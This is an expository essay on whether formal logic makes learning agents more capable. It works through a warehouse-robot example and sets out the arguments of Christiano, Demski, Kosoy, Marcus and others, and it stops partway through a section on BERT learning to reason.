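# Does adding formal logical reasoning to learning agents make them much more capable?

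## Learning agents, first-order logic and the claim in dispute

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions and uses data or reward to improve its choices. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects and their relations, with exact rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Much of early artificial intelligence relied on logic, but today's most capable systems are based on learning. Researchers disagree about whether adding formal logical reasoning to a strong learning agent would make it much more capable.

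The logical tradition goes back to John McCarthy, a founder of AI. In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle describes McCarthy's proposal that designers write down what a system needs to know in a formal language, and that a general-purpose algorithm use this knowledge to work out what to do. People could then read the system's knowledge and improve its behaviour by adding sentences. Many formal languages followed, and first-order logic remained prominent as a general and powerful choice. Belle wrote the paper for an audience that largely regards the logical approach as out of date.

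### The agent loop

A learning agent could be a robot that fetches crates in a warehouse. It receives an observation (a camera image, the next order), takes an action (driving up the ramp to aisle 3), and gets a numerical reward of 1 if the crate arrives intact or 0 if something breaks. An update then changes how the robot chooses actions, and the loop repeats with the next observation.

The update can be very simple. Suppose the robot keeps an estimate of how much reward each route brings, and after every trip replaces it with

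new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate).

If the estimate for the ramp is 0.50 and the crate arrives intact, the estimate rises to 0.55. If the next crate breaks, the estimate falls to 0.495. Over many trips, the robot increasingly chooses the routes that work. Larger systems replace the list of estimates with a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions with good results become more likely.

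van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, set out the standard vocabulary. The agent's policy is the function that maps each state to an action. The environment consists of a transition function, which produces the next state, and a reward function. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, has the same picture, with an agent whose only goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Nothing in the picture fixes what goes on inside the agent. After thousands of deliveries the robot may handle glassware gently without containing anything that looks like a sentence about glass, or its designers may have put such a sentence there on the first day.

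A language model with tools fits the same description. By itself the model only turns text into more text. van Duijn and colleagues call the code around it the harness: it builds the prompts, runs the tools and feeds the results back. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) writes out one run of such an agent as a sequence:

o₁, y₁, a₁, o₂, y₂, a₂, …, r

The model receives a goal and a first observation o₁. It writes a chain of thought y₁, which is intermediate reasoning in ordinary text, and then an action a₁, such as a tool call or a piece of code. The environment returns the next observation o₂, and the cycle repeats until the end, when a single reward r is given based on whether the task succeeded. For example, a coding agent's goal might be to repair a program. Its actions might be opening files and running tests, and its reward might be 1 if all the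 tests pass.

Van Duijn and colleagues explain that such an agent can learn in two ways. Its weights can stay fixed while earlier attempts and their results accumulate in the prompt and change what it does next. Alternatively, training can use the reward to change the weights. A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained in the second way and uses long chains of thought. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists reasoning, planning, memory and tool use among the abilities that reinforcement learning can improve.

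### First-order logic in a warehouse

Propositional logic, the simplest formal logic, treats statements such as "it is raining" as whole units that are true or false, and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". First-order logic also represents the parts of a statement, using names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃).

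Here are three facts and one rule:

- Fragile(vase): the vase is fragile.
- In(vase, crate7): the vase is in crate 7.
- In(hammer, crate9): the hammer is in crate 9.
- ∀x ∀y (Fragile(x) ∧ In(x, y) → Careful(y)): for all x and y, if x is fragile and x is in y, then y needs careful handling.

None of the facts mentions careful handling. A new one follows in three steps:

1. The rule holds for every x and y, so it holds for the vase and crate 7: Fragile(vase) ∧ In(vase, crate7) → Careful(crate7).
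2. The first two facts together give Fragile(vase) ∧ In(vase, crate7).
3. From "if A then B" and A, logic permits B: Careful(crate7).

The steps depend only on the form of the sentences, so the derivation still works if nonsense words replace "vase" and "fragile". It is trustworthy because of a relation that logicians call entailment. *Unifying Logic and Probability*, a review by Stuart Russell, defines entailment through possible worlds, which are all the ways things could be. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every world where the first is true. In every world where the four lines above are true, crate 7 needs careful handling.

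The four lines entail neither that crate 9 needs care nor that it can take a knock. To reach the second conclusion, we would have to add that the hammer is not fragile, that crate 9 holds nothing else, and that fragile contents are the only reason for care. People assume such things without noticing. In his lecture slides on the same subject, Russell asks how many children Bill has if Bill is William's father and Bill is Junior's father. A database would return 2. In full first-order logic, Bill could have any number of children from one upwards, because "William" and "Junior" might name the same boy and Bill might have other children whom nobody has mentioned.

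The quantifier becomes more useful as the warehouse grows. With 1,000 items and 200 crates, propositional logic needs a separate rule for each pairing ("if the vase is fragile and the vase is in crate 7, then crate 7 needs care"), which makes 200,000 rules, and each new crate adds another 1,000. The first-order version is still one line, and it covers any crates added later. Russell puts the rules of chess at about one page in first-order logic and about 100,000 pages in propositional logic, where every combination of piece, square and move number needs its own symbol. As a table of transitions from one complete board position to the next, the rules would take about 10³⁸ pages.

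Quantifiers also force a writer to be exact. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a paper on translating problems from ordinary language into logic, contrasts ∀x ∃y Loves(x, y), "every person loves someone", with ∃y ∀x Loves(x, y), "there is one person whom everyone loves". The formulas differ only in the order of their quantifiers. Anyone formalising an English sentence like "a scanner fits every crate" has to choose between these orders, because the sentence could mean either one scanner for the whole warehouse or a different scanner for each crate.

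### Solvers and proof assistants

A person can do the crate derivation by hand. For anything larger, people use a solver, a program that takes formal statements and works out by fixed rules what follows from them or whether they can all be true together. Z3 is a widely used one. A course page from the University of Maryland has a small example with three statements a, b and c, each true or false. The input is the formula

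(a or not b) and (not a or c).

Z3 returns an assignment that makes it true, with all three variables false. The user then adds a constraint that excludes this solution, and Z3 returns another, with b false and c true. Finally, the user adds "not a, and b". Z3 now returns "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, which means that no assignment satisfies all the constraints. If b is true, a must be true as well, but the last constraint makes a false.

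This consistency test can also prove conclusions. To check whether crate 7 needs care, the user gives the solver the three facts, the rule and the negation of the conclusion, "crate 7 does not need care". The solver returns "unsat", which means the conclusion is true in every possible world where the facts and the rule hold. The same test on crate 9 returns "sat", along with an example of a world where crate 9 does not need care.

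A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks a proof of a formal statement and either accepts it or reports an error at the step that does not follow. Mathematicians or AI systems mostly find the proofs, although proof assistants include routines that fill in small gaps. Many proof assistants use higher-order logics, which, unlike first-order logic, can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) notes as a drawback that higher-order logic can express true statements that may have no finite proof.

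Neither program can check whether the formal statement matches what its writer meant. If someone types crate 9 when they mean crate 7, the solver will give a correct answer about crate 9.

### Why a solver may never stop

A sentence is valid if it is true in every possible world. A conclusion follows from some premises exactly when the sentence "if the premises, then the conclusion" is valid. Kurt Gödel proved around 1930 that every valid first-order sentence has a finite proof. So in principle, given enough time, a program can find that proof by going through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and testing whether each one is a correct proof of the sentence. The program stops when it finds a proof, but if the sentence is not valid, no proof exists and the program runs forever.

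Real solvers search much more cleverly than this, but no search method can remove the problem. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid. *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023) uses the usual term for this, "semi-decidable", which means that a program can confirm every valid sentence but will run forever on some that are not valid.

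Suppose the warehouse records contain the rule that every delivery has a next delivery, and someone asks whether delivery 1 was late. A program that keeps deriving consequences will produce delivery 2, delivery 3, delivery 4 and so on, and never answer. A person can see this at once, and a programmer can write a test that catches the pattern. Church and Turing's theorem implies that any such set of tests will miss other patterns. An hour without an answer gives the user little information, because a proof may be a minute away or may not exist.

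In practice, people set a time limit, and solvers can stop without reaching a definite answer. *Basic Commands*, a guide to Z3, lists "unknown" as a third possible result besides "sat" and "unsat". An agent that has to act by a deadline needs such a limit.

The other remedy is to use only part of the language. Propositional logic is decidable because a formula with n symbols has a finite number of assignments to check, 2ⁿ, though 30 symbols already give about a billion. The crate example is decidable too, because it names a few fixed objects and has no rule that generates new ones. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) describes how AI researchers turned to restricted fragments like these because of undecidability. One such fragment is Horn logic, whose rules have the form "if all these conditions hold, then this one conclusion holds", as the crate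 rule does. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on closely related rules.

### Four places where logic can enter

Imagine an engineer who wants the warehouse agent to handle crates of glass properly. Logic could turn up in four places.

One kind of logical reasoning is what the network learns by itself, when the engineer trains the agent on deliveries or text and adds nothing else. The network may come to behave as though it applied the crate rule, even to crates that were not in its training data. A language model may also write out the three steps of the derivation in its chain of thought, but no separate component guarantees that the steps are right.

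Designers can also build logic into the agent's representation, so that it works with facts like In(vase, crate7) instead of raw text or pixels, or into its policy, so that it chooses actions by logical rules. Kimura, Ono and colleagues did this for text-based games in *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic*. Their method extracts first-order facts from the game's text and from ConceptNet, a network of word meanings, and then trains a policy in a kind of neural network whose rules people can read. Belle describes a lighter form, in which designers add a penalty to the training objective whenever the network's predictions break a given formula. The formula affects the weights during training and need not be kept afterwards.

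An agent can also use formal logic by calling a solver. A language model translates the problem into formal statements, sends them to the solver and reads the result. In the agent's loop, the call is an action and the solver's answer is the next observation. The solver's inference is exact, so the weak point is the translation.

The last is a checker, a program that accepts or rejects a plan or proof the agent has produced by any method. For mathematics the checker is a proof assistant. In the warehouse it could be a program that blocks any plan to stack something heavy on a crate marked Careful. The engineer can use the verdict as a filter while the agent is working, or as the reward while it trains.

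Belle mentions that people can also use logic to describe a learning system from the outside, for example to define what would make it fair. That may help those people, but it doesn't give the agent anything to reason with, so it falls outside the dispute.

### The claim

The disputed claim is that a learning agent with first-order logic, or another formal way of reasoning, added to it would be much more capable than the same agent without it. ("Adding logic" and "much more" can each mean several things.)

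Supporters of the claim expect learning alone to leave a gap that formal reasoning can fill. Belle doubts that a purely neural approach is robust enough and wants systems that combine learning with formal reasoning. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, a critique of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, states this view most briefly: "Agents don't just learn, they reason."

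Those who reject the claim expect a capable learner to acquire whatever reasoning is useful, so they think a separate logic component would add little. Christiano leans this way in Arbital's *Learning and logic*. He grants that logic can state a goal very precisely, but calls it "often a terrible internal representation" and prefers algorithms that learn their own representations.

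## The arguments over whether a capable learner needs logic

Christiano's remark about terrible internal representations comes from an essay that is mostly about a shortcoming of learning. The copy on Arbital, a website for technical explanations, is undated, but its page number is lower than that of a comment Yudkowsky (2016) posted there on 16 March. The essay is therefore probably older than both the comment and today's language models.

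### Goals that nobody can score

Christiano worries about tasks where the learner gets no feedback on how well it did. For example, if we ask a machine for the mass of the Higgs boson without knowing the answer ourselves, we can't reward it for being right.

The simplest case comes from logic. A program f takes two inputs and outputs a 0 or a 1. It is short to write but would take centuries to run. Given x, the learner has to find a y for which f(x, y) = 1. The goal is exact, but f is too slow to check the learner's answer, so the learner never gets a reward. If f were fast, this would be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

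Christiano thinks theorem provers lag far behind learning systems because of how they represent what they know. His example is a set of facts about the order of three things, X, Y and Z, which are easier to handle as points on a line than as a list of inequalities. For 100 crates ordered by weight, a full list of comparisons has 4,950 entries. A logic program can store only the 99 comparisons between neighbours and derive the rest from the rule that if x is heavier than y and y is heavier than z, then x is heavier than z. But comparing the heaviest crate with the lightest then takes 98 applications of the rule. If the crates are instead represented as a row in order of weight, comparing any two only requires looking at their positions.

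The row can force the robot to guess, though. If the robot knows only that crate 1 is heavier than crate 2 and heavier than crate 3, it must still put crates 2 and 3 in some order, and it has no grounds for either. The two sentences record what it knows without ordering crates 2 and 3. That is a reason to let the algorithm choose its representation, as Christiano wants, but it also means that sentences will sometimes be the right choice.

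Christiano is also sceptical of training a learner on logic directly, by sampling sentences, having it guess whether each is true, and correcting it. This works only for sentences simple enough to check, and the interesting ones are those that nobody can check. The learner would have to transfer its skill to these harder sentences, and nobody could tell whether it had. Christiano finds such transfer plausible for something like multiplication, but he doubts that seeing enough easy cases would teach a learner to reason soundly about logic in general, because judging a hard sentence draws on many different abilities.

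### A forecaster and a challenger

Christiano's own proposal, which he calls extremely preliminary, uses two learners. A forecaster gives every sentence a probability of being true, and a challenger looks for sentences whose probabilities contradict one another. In each round, the challenger picks some sentences, and the forecaster gives each one a probability without seeing the others. If the probabilities contradict one another, the forecaster is penalized and the challenger is rewarded.

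The challenger has four kinds of check. Anything the system has observed to be true must get probability 1. Obviously equivalent sentences must get the same probability. Joining a general rule to one of its own instances must leave its probability unchanged, since "all crates are sealed" already covers "crate 7 is sealed". The remaining check is

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Let A be "crate 7 needs careful handling" and B be "crate 7 holds glass". Suppose the forecaster gives A a probability of 0.7, "A and B" 0.3, and "A and not B" 0.2. A crate that needs care either holds glass or doesn't, so the last two numbers should add up to 0.7. They add up to only 0.5, so the challenger has found a gap of 0.2.

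The check doesn't show which number is wrong, because either lowering the 0.7 to 0.5 or raising the 0.2 to 0.4 would make the numbers consistent. Christiano suggests basing the penalty on the distance to the nearest consistent set of numbers, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here the nearest set is about 0.63, 0.37 and 0.26, so all three numbers change a little.

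Passing the check doesn't make the forecaster right. It could answer 0.7, 0.7 and 0 and pass, even if crate 7 holds only hammers. Only observations and further checks can rule out such errors. No real forecaster will avoid every violation, but Christiano notes that one that did would have probabilities that match a genuine distribution over the possible worlds that fit the observations.

The checks can still expose some contradictions without a rule of mathematical induction. Suppose the forecaster assigns a probability near 1 to delivery 0 being on time, and to the rule that whenever one delivery is on time, the next one is too. Suppose it also assigns a probability near 1 to delivery 1,000,000 being late. The challenger can check the forecast for delivery 500,000, then for the middle of whichever half contains the switch from on time to late, and so on. After about 20 checks, it finds two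 neighbouring deliveries that the forecaster rates as likely on time and likely late, which contradicts the forecaster's own rule. If the probability falls gradually, the difference between neighbours may be tiny, although Christiano thinks a cleverer strategy can limit the loss.

The scheme could fail because training may not correct the inconsistencies that matter. The forecaster will always have some inconsistencies that the challenger can find, so training never finishes and keeps correcting whatever the challenger happens to attack. Suppose we want to know whether a new shelving plan is safe. The challenger can collect rewards forever by catching mistakes about the digits of large numbers, which steadily improves the forecaster's predictions about digits without improving its predictions about shelves. Christiano writes that without a fix for this, "the whole thing is useless."

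Christiano considers several approaches, though he has no principled reason to expect any of them to work. One is to reward the challenger more for errors on sentences that are correlated with the shelving question according to the forecaster's own predictions. But a forecaster that is badly wrong about shelves may also be wrong about what bears on them. Alternatively, a third learner could score relevance, starting from the shelving question and spreading outwards to related sentences. Another option is to reward the challenger more for errors in short sentences, which would at least make the forecaster take simple arguments into account.

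He sees another gap. Mathematicians believe many things on evidence that falls short of proof, and the four checks can't make the forecaster adopt such beliefs. A human judge could, but then a powerful challenger would gain by misleading the judge.

In this design, logic supplies the training signal, and the forecaster can represent sentences in any form. Logic's role here is closer to that of the checker in the warehouse than to that of a logic engine inside the agent. Christiano's objection is therefore narrower than his phrase suggests. He opposes hand-coded rules that do the agent's reasoning, but still wants exact rules for scoring that reasoning.

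He expressed more confidence in learning in a later comment on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*. There he wrote that one could "definitely make an entire AI out of learning alone", by evolution or by reinforcement learning without an explicit model of the world. He called this the single most likely possibility, although not a particularly likely one. As for logic, he found it hard to say what a useful technique would look like, apart from running the agent for a while. (Reasoning models, with their long chains of thought, now do something like that.)

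Evolution produced animals that reason without a built-in theorem prover, which is a good precedent for thinking that a capable learner is possible without formal logic, although the process took billions of years. The dispute is about how much logic would add to a learner, and a learner that could manage without logic could still gain a great deal from it.

### Practice on invented puzzles

Some of the people who worked most with logic never meant to build agents out of it. Nate Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI, wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based. He wanted a theory of how a reasoner should treat claims that it can't work out in time, and he used logic because mathematics has no better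 tool for claims like "this program outputs 7". One reviewer expected agents to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic when it was useful. Soares agreed that agents would use rules of thumb, but replied that rules approximating a method that wouldn't work probably won't work well either.

In 2019 Abram Demski, also of MIRI, made a more direct case that capable agents would use logic. He starts from the claim that learning to predict what its camera will show next helps the robot earn reward, even though prediction isn't its aim. The robot could learn without predicting, by keeping a stock of strategies, scoring each by the reward it brings, and dropping the bad ones. But reward arrives only once per delivery, while the camera gives the robot something to predict at every moment. A robot that predicts can learn how the lift behaves by watching other robots use it, before it has taken the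 lift itself.

Demski thinks logic may help in the same way. An agent can make up puzzles about what follows from what, or about what a program will output, and practise on them without any new data from the world. From the puzzles it can check, it learns methods to use on the ones it can't. In his chess example, an agent that has understood the rules, perhaps from an explanation, shouldn't need thousands of real games to play well. It can work through positions by itself, so its progress is limited by thinking time instead. If Demski saw an agent pick up chess this quickly, he would suspect that it had learned from imagined games.

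The chess example gives only modest support to logic. An agent with a simulator of the game can play against itself without using any logical sentences. Demski answers that designers have to set up such self-play, whereas he wants it to come naturally from the way the agent thinks. His answer is about agents that choose their own exercises, and a network could in principle learn to choose them. He raised the same worry about prediction, saying that a strategy trained on reward alone could learn to predict internally, so building prediction in might only give it a head start.

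Christiano's relevance problem also applies here. Most puzzles an agent could invent have no bearing on anything it will do. The practice helps only if the agent can tell which invented situations resemble its own.

### Judging an agent by its regret

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, replied that we should first decide what an agent has to achieve and argue about its inner workings later. Her usual standard is a regret bound.

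Regret is the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. Say the ramp brings an average reward of 0.8 per trip and the lift brings 0.6. If the robot takes the lift on 20 of its first 100 trips while learning that the ramp is better, its expected regret is 20 × 0.2 = 4.

A regret bound is a guarantee that regret stays within some limit in every environment of a given class. In many bounds, the limit grows with the square root of the number of trips. If it equals the square root, total regret is at most 10 after 100 trips and at most 100 after 10,000. The limit on average regret per trip falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which is one way to define learning. Two agents with the same bound count as equally good by this standard, even if only one of them proves theorems.

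Prediction does well under this test. Regret bounds are stated only in terms of reward, yet the algorithms Kosoy uses to prove them predict with a model of the environment, so nobody had to assume that prediction was useful. She wanted a similar demonstration for logic and was not convinced that one existed. Demski didn't reject the standard, but he was less sure which notion of regret was right. He thought a good theory of reasoning was worth having even before anyone could show that it improved a bound.

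They also disagreed about getting things right on the first attempt. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy describes irreversible situations, called traps, where no useful regret bound exists. For example, the robot might find two unmarked buttons, one that permanently doubles the warehouse's output and one that permanently shuts it down. If the robot could be in either of two worlds that differ only in which button is which, no policy does well in both.

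Demski suggested that an agent with logic can make many attempts in its head before its first attempt in the world. Kosoy answered that if a property is provably impossible, no agent has it, however it is built. Which of them is right about the buttons depends on what the robot has already seen. If nothing it has seen distinguishes the two buttons, it can't deduce how they differ. If it has seen a wiring diagram, it may be able to deduce the answer and save the warehouse by thinking before it presses a button.

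### A robot with a computer attached

Kosoy then sketched what she called Turing reinforcement learning, a way to get Demski's benefit without theorem proving. Besides acting in the world, the agent can use a computer to run any program for a limited time and read the output. It knows from the start that these computations give consistent answers.

Suppose the waiting time at the warehouse lift depends on every crate in the building. A 20-line program calculates the waiting time correctly by simulating every crate, but it takes a minute to run, and the robot has five seconds to choose a route. Another program always gives the same answers in one second, but it is 2,000 lines long because it treats hundreds of special cases separately.

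A long hypothesis generally takes more evidence to learn than a short one, because there are many more hypotheses of the same length to rule out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot needs ten deliveries of evidence for each line of a program and makes 100 deliveries a day. It can learn that the lift behaves like the short, 20-line program from 200 deliveries, in two days, but that program is too slow to help it choose a route. Learning that the lift behaves like the long, 2,000-line program would take 20,000 deliveries, or 200 days.

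The robot can instead learn a fact about the programs. At night, when it has no deliveries, it runs both on made-up arrangements of crates and compares the outputs. If this also takes ten examples for each line of the long program, it needs 20,000 comparisons, which 100 processors can finish in under four hours. It has now learned that the lift behaves like the short program, and that the short program gives the same answers as the long one. So it can use the long one after two days of deliveries and one night of computing.

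Under Kosoy's proposed guarantee, the agent needs enough real observations to match the complexity of the physical hypothesis and enough computations to match the complexity of the mathematical one. The method replaces some of the experience needed for learning with computation, which helps when computation is plentiful and observations arrive slowly.

A proof that the two programs always agree would be better than a night of tests because it would cover every arrangement of crates. The tests cover only 20,000 and might miss a rare case where the programs differ. But no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they agree, and Kosoy doubts that an agent with realistic resources could reason about programs with anything like the full strength of formal proof. She allows that designers might build in some knowledge of what programs mean, which would bring the method closer to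 logic.

Kosoy took a similar approach to a problem that seems well suited to logic. Two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, after each has received the other's source code. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. MIRI researchers had found a solution based on a theorem about provability, in which each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. In Kosoy's version, both programs run for a random length of time and must always have an answer ready. A program starts with "cooperate", simulates its opponent, and copies the opponent's latest answer. If the game is likely to run long enough, neither player gains by switching to a different program. However, the changed rules make the problem easier, and the proof-based solution doesn't need a random running time.

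By 2023 Kosoy had renamed her design "metacognitive agents". *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares it with logical induction, a method from MIRI for assigning probabilities to logical sentences and improving them over time. Logical induction guarantees good beliefs in the long run, but it guarantees nothing about reaching goals or learning at a useful rate. It also works through a fixed sequence of theorems, but Kosoy wants an agent that decides which programs are worth running.

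She still includes a logic among her candidate languages for describing complicated worlds. It has uncertainty built in, although she had not fully worked out what its formulas mean. She also finds it plausible that deep learning already learns efficiently from a rich range of simple hypotheses, which would leave less for any such language to add.

### The public dispute over symbols

Outside this small group, the argument is about neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Its best-known advocate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, starts his essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) from the premise that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalising, while symbolic systems are the other way round.

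Marcus considers variables very important. Because the crate rule uses the variables x and y, it covers porcelain owls as soon as someone records that they are fragile. A network that has handled thousands of crates of glass may treat the owls correctly, but it isn't guaranteed to. But someone has to notice that the owls are fragile, and the rule can't do that. Networks are good at recognising new kinds of fragile object, so Marcus wants both networks and rules.

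Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, give a fuller version of the case. A network outputs probabilities, so it can give some probability to an action that a safety rule forbids. Experts often know things that are hard to learn from the available data, and it is hard to build that knowledge into a network. Networks also tend to do worse when the world stops resembling their training data. Belle and Marcus admit that logic alone failed for good reasons. Nobody can write down everything an agent needs to know, few useful statements are true without exception, and purely logical methods are poorly suited to camera images. They conclude that neurosymbolic AI isn't sufficient for progress but is probably necessary, mainly because reliable answers about the world require a model of it.

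The weak step in the argument is the claim that explicit logic is necessary. Even if an agent needs a model of the world, that model doesn't have to consist of explicit symbols, since a network might learn one in its weights. Part of Belle and Marcus's evidence that language models reason unreliably is also a 2022 study, which predates reasoning models. The argument about guarantees is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how good networks become. A program that blocks forbidden actions will block them however capable the network is, as long as someone has written the rule correctly. Adding a formula to the training objective gives a weaker assurance because, as Belle and Marcus note, a network trained this way may still violate the formula afterwards.

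Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, opposes adding logic to learning systems, and Belle collects his remarks on the subject. Hinton compared work on symbols to funding research on gasoline engines, and in 2020 he predicted that deep learning would be able to do everything. In a 2023 interview he argued that crows solve puzzles without language by changing the strengths of connections between neurons, so an artificial network must be able to learn complicated things in the same way.

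Belle replies that we don't yet know how a bird's neurons produce its abilities, so it's unclear whether our much simpler networks share the properties that matter. He adds that the symbolic approach never depended on finding symbols in the brain. People built aeroplanes by understanding aerodynamics, without copying feathers, and they built calculators long before they knew much about neurons.

I think the crow defeats one claim and leaves another alone. → 

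Crows are good evidence that a network can solve puzzles without explicit symbols, but they aren't evidence for or against the idea that such symbols would make it much better at puzzles. Humans also learn by changing connections between neurons, and they get much further in mathematics with written symbols than without them.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers have tried since the 1950s to build human insights about the world into their machines, and that methods using large amounts of computation for search and learning have repeatedly overtaken these attempts, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). On this view, a logic component might help for a while, but the gain would disappear as computation gets cheaper. Sutton repeated the argument in 2025, saying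 that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake."

Critics point to Stockfish, the best chess program at the time of the article, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. This weakens Sutton's argument less than it seems to, because going through a tree of moves is search, which Sutton favours. The same point leaves a gap in his argument, though, since a theorem prover is also a search program, contains no human insights about crates or chess, and can make use of a faster computer. Sutton's history counts heavily against having people write down knowledge, but much less against a general program that works out what follows from it.

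Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984, is the clearest case of writing down the knowledge. It states common sense as formal rules, such as "people love their children", and now holds more than 25 million of them. Leslie Kaelbling, an MIT roboticist who will use any method that improves her robots, told the magazine that turning common sense into mathematics was almost surely a bad idea because so many of the rules have exceptions. Her former student Jiayuan Mao hopes for systems that invent their own symbols and ways of reasoning with them. Sutton's complaint about manual crafting would hardly apply to such a system, which would also come close to what Christiano asked for.

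In April 2026 Marcus said that the argument was turning in his favour. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as "plainly neurosymbolic" and argues that adding bits of symbolic AI can do a lot more than scaling alone. The symbolic part he means is ordinary program code around a language model. Sutton's opponents can fairly count that code as something other than a bigger network, but it isn't first-order logic, and its success is weak evidence for adding a theorem prover.

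In a footnote, Belle and Marcus ask whether attaching a Python interpreter to a language model counts as neurosymbolic in the same way as attaching a logic solver, but they leave the question open. If the interpreter counts, so does the computer attached to Kosoy's robot, even though she proposed it as a way to do without logic.

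## How much logic a neural network learns without an added reasoner

A network with no logic component already does some logical reasoning, so an added component is worth only what it contributes beyond that. How much reasoning the network does alone depends on what it could compute with ideal weights and on which weights training finds. The theory of ideal weights is quite favourable to networks, but experiments on training give more mixed results.

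### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text takes in a weighted average of information from other positions, a step called attention. After the last layer, the network outputs a result, such as the next token or a yes or no.

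Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, proved that a single sentence of first-order logic can describe everything such a pass does, provided the logic also has a majority quantifier M, meaning "for at least half". If the text is a string of a's and b's, the sentence

∃i (a(i) ∧ b(i+1))

is true when an a comes directly before a b somewhere in the string. The sentence M i b(i) is true when at least half of the letters are b's. For any transformer that answers yes or no, there is a sentence of this kind that is true for exactly the texts that get a yes. The proof assumes that the network's numbers become slightly more precise as the text gets longer, in proportion to the logarithm of its length.

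The majority quantifier is needed because attention can average over the whole text, which amounts to taking a vote, and plain first-order logic can't express that. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), plain first-order logic is enough only for a simplified transformer whose attention picks out specific positions instead of averaging.

The theorem does not prove that language models reason logically, because the formula describes whatever the network does. Even a transformer that gets every logic puzzle wrong has such a formula. The variable i stands for a position in the text. When the warehouse robot reads "the vase is in crate 7", the formula can state that the second word is "vase", but it has no variable that stands for a vase or a crate.

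The theorem implies that no transformer can do a task in one pass if no sentence of this kind can express the task for texts of every length. The reverse may not hold, since Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many of these sentences describe tasks no transformer can do. A network with 40 layers does 40 rounds of computation in one pass, however long the text is. Suppose the text lists one-way conveyor belts between stations, and the question is whether a crate at station 1 can reach station 900. Following the belts takes more rounds as the map grows. If some standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, no transformer can answer this question in one pass for maps of every size, although a large one may be able to answer it for every map a real warehouse needs.

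### What a chain of thought adds

Each token in a chain of thought becomes input for the next pass, so the network can carry results forward. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for a text of n tokens:

- With about log n intermediate tokens, the network gains little. They found no reasoning problem where so short a chain would help.
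- With about n tokens, it can imitate any finite-state machine, such as a lift controller that switches between a fixed set of states as commands arrive.
- With about n² tokens, it can answer the conveyor question.
- If the number of tokens may grow as any fixed power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n.

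The class P includes deciding whether a set of Horn rules without variables is satisfiable. The crate rule becomes such a set if it is written out separately for every item and every crate. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, explains that a transformer can imitate any computer program if the length of the chain is unlimited.

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token in the chain records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step, so a computation of t steps takes t tokens. To read the current square of the tape, the network adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, then finds the last token that records a write there.

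These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not produce them. The construction also uses an idealised form of attention and small changes to the usual architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes probably takes too much compute to be practical.

A theorem prover is a program, so a transformer with a long enough chain of thought could carry out its steps one by one. An agent with access to a computer can more easily write a small prover or install Z3, then run it. Giving such an agent a solver changes how much computation an answer takes and how often the answer is right, but it doesn't enlarge the set of problems the agent can solve in principle, and Church and Turing's theorem limits the agent just as much with the solver as without it.

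Those differences can be very large. Suppose a proof search takes a billion steps. A solver might need a few seconds, while a model that writes one step per token, at 100 tokens a second, would need almost four months. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.9999, it has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake. Models can catch some of their own mistakes, so the real odds may be better. An agent may also fail to install a solver that was available to it, in which case giving it one could raise its score a lot without making anything new computable.

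### BERT and the meaningless adjectives

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that training can leave a network far short of what it could do. They trained BERT, a small, early transformer, on a set of problems they named SimpleLogic. A problem might state that Alice is smart and cautious, give the rule "if smart and cautious, then sad", and ask whether Alice is sad. The adjectives carry no meaning. Each problem has up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and the longest proofs need six steps in a row. BERT has to answer true or false in a single pass.

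The researchers first set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one step of reasoning. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps, which means the network was large enough for the task.

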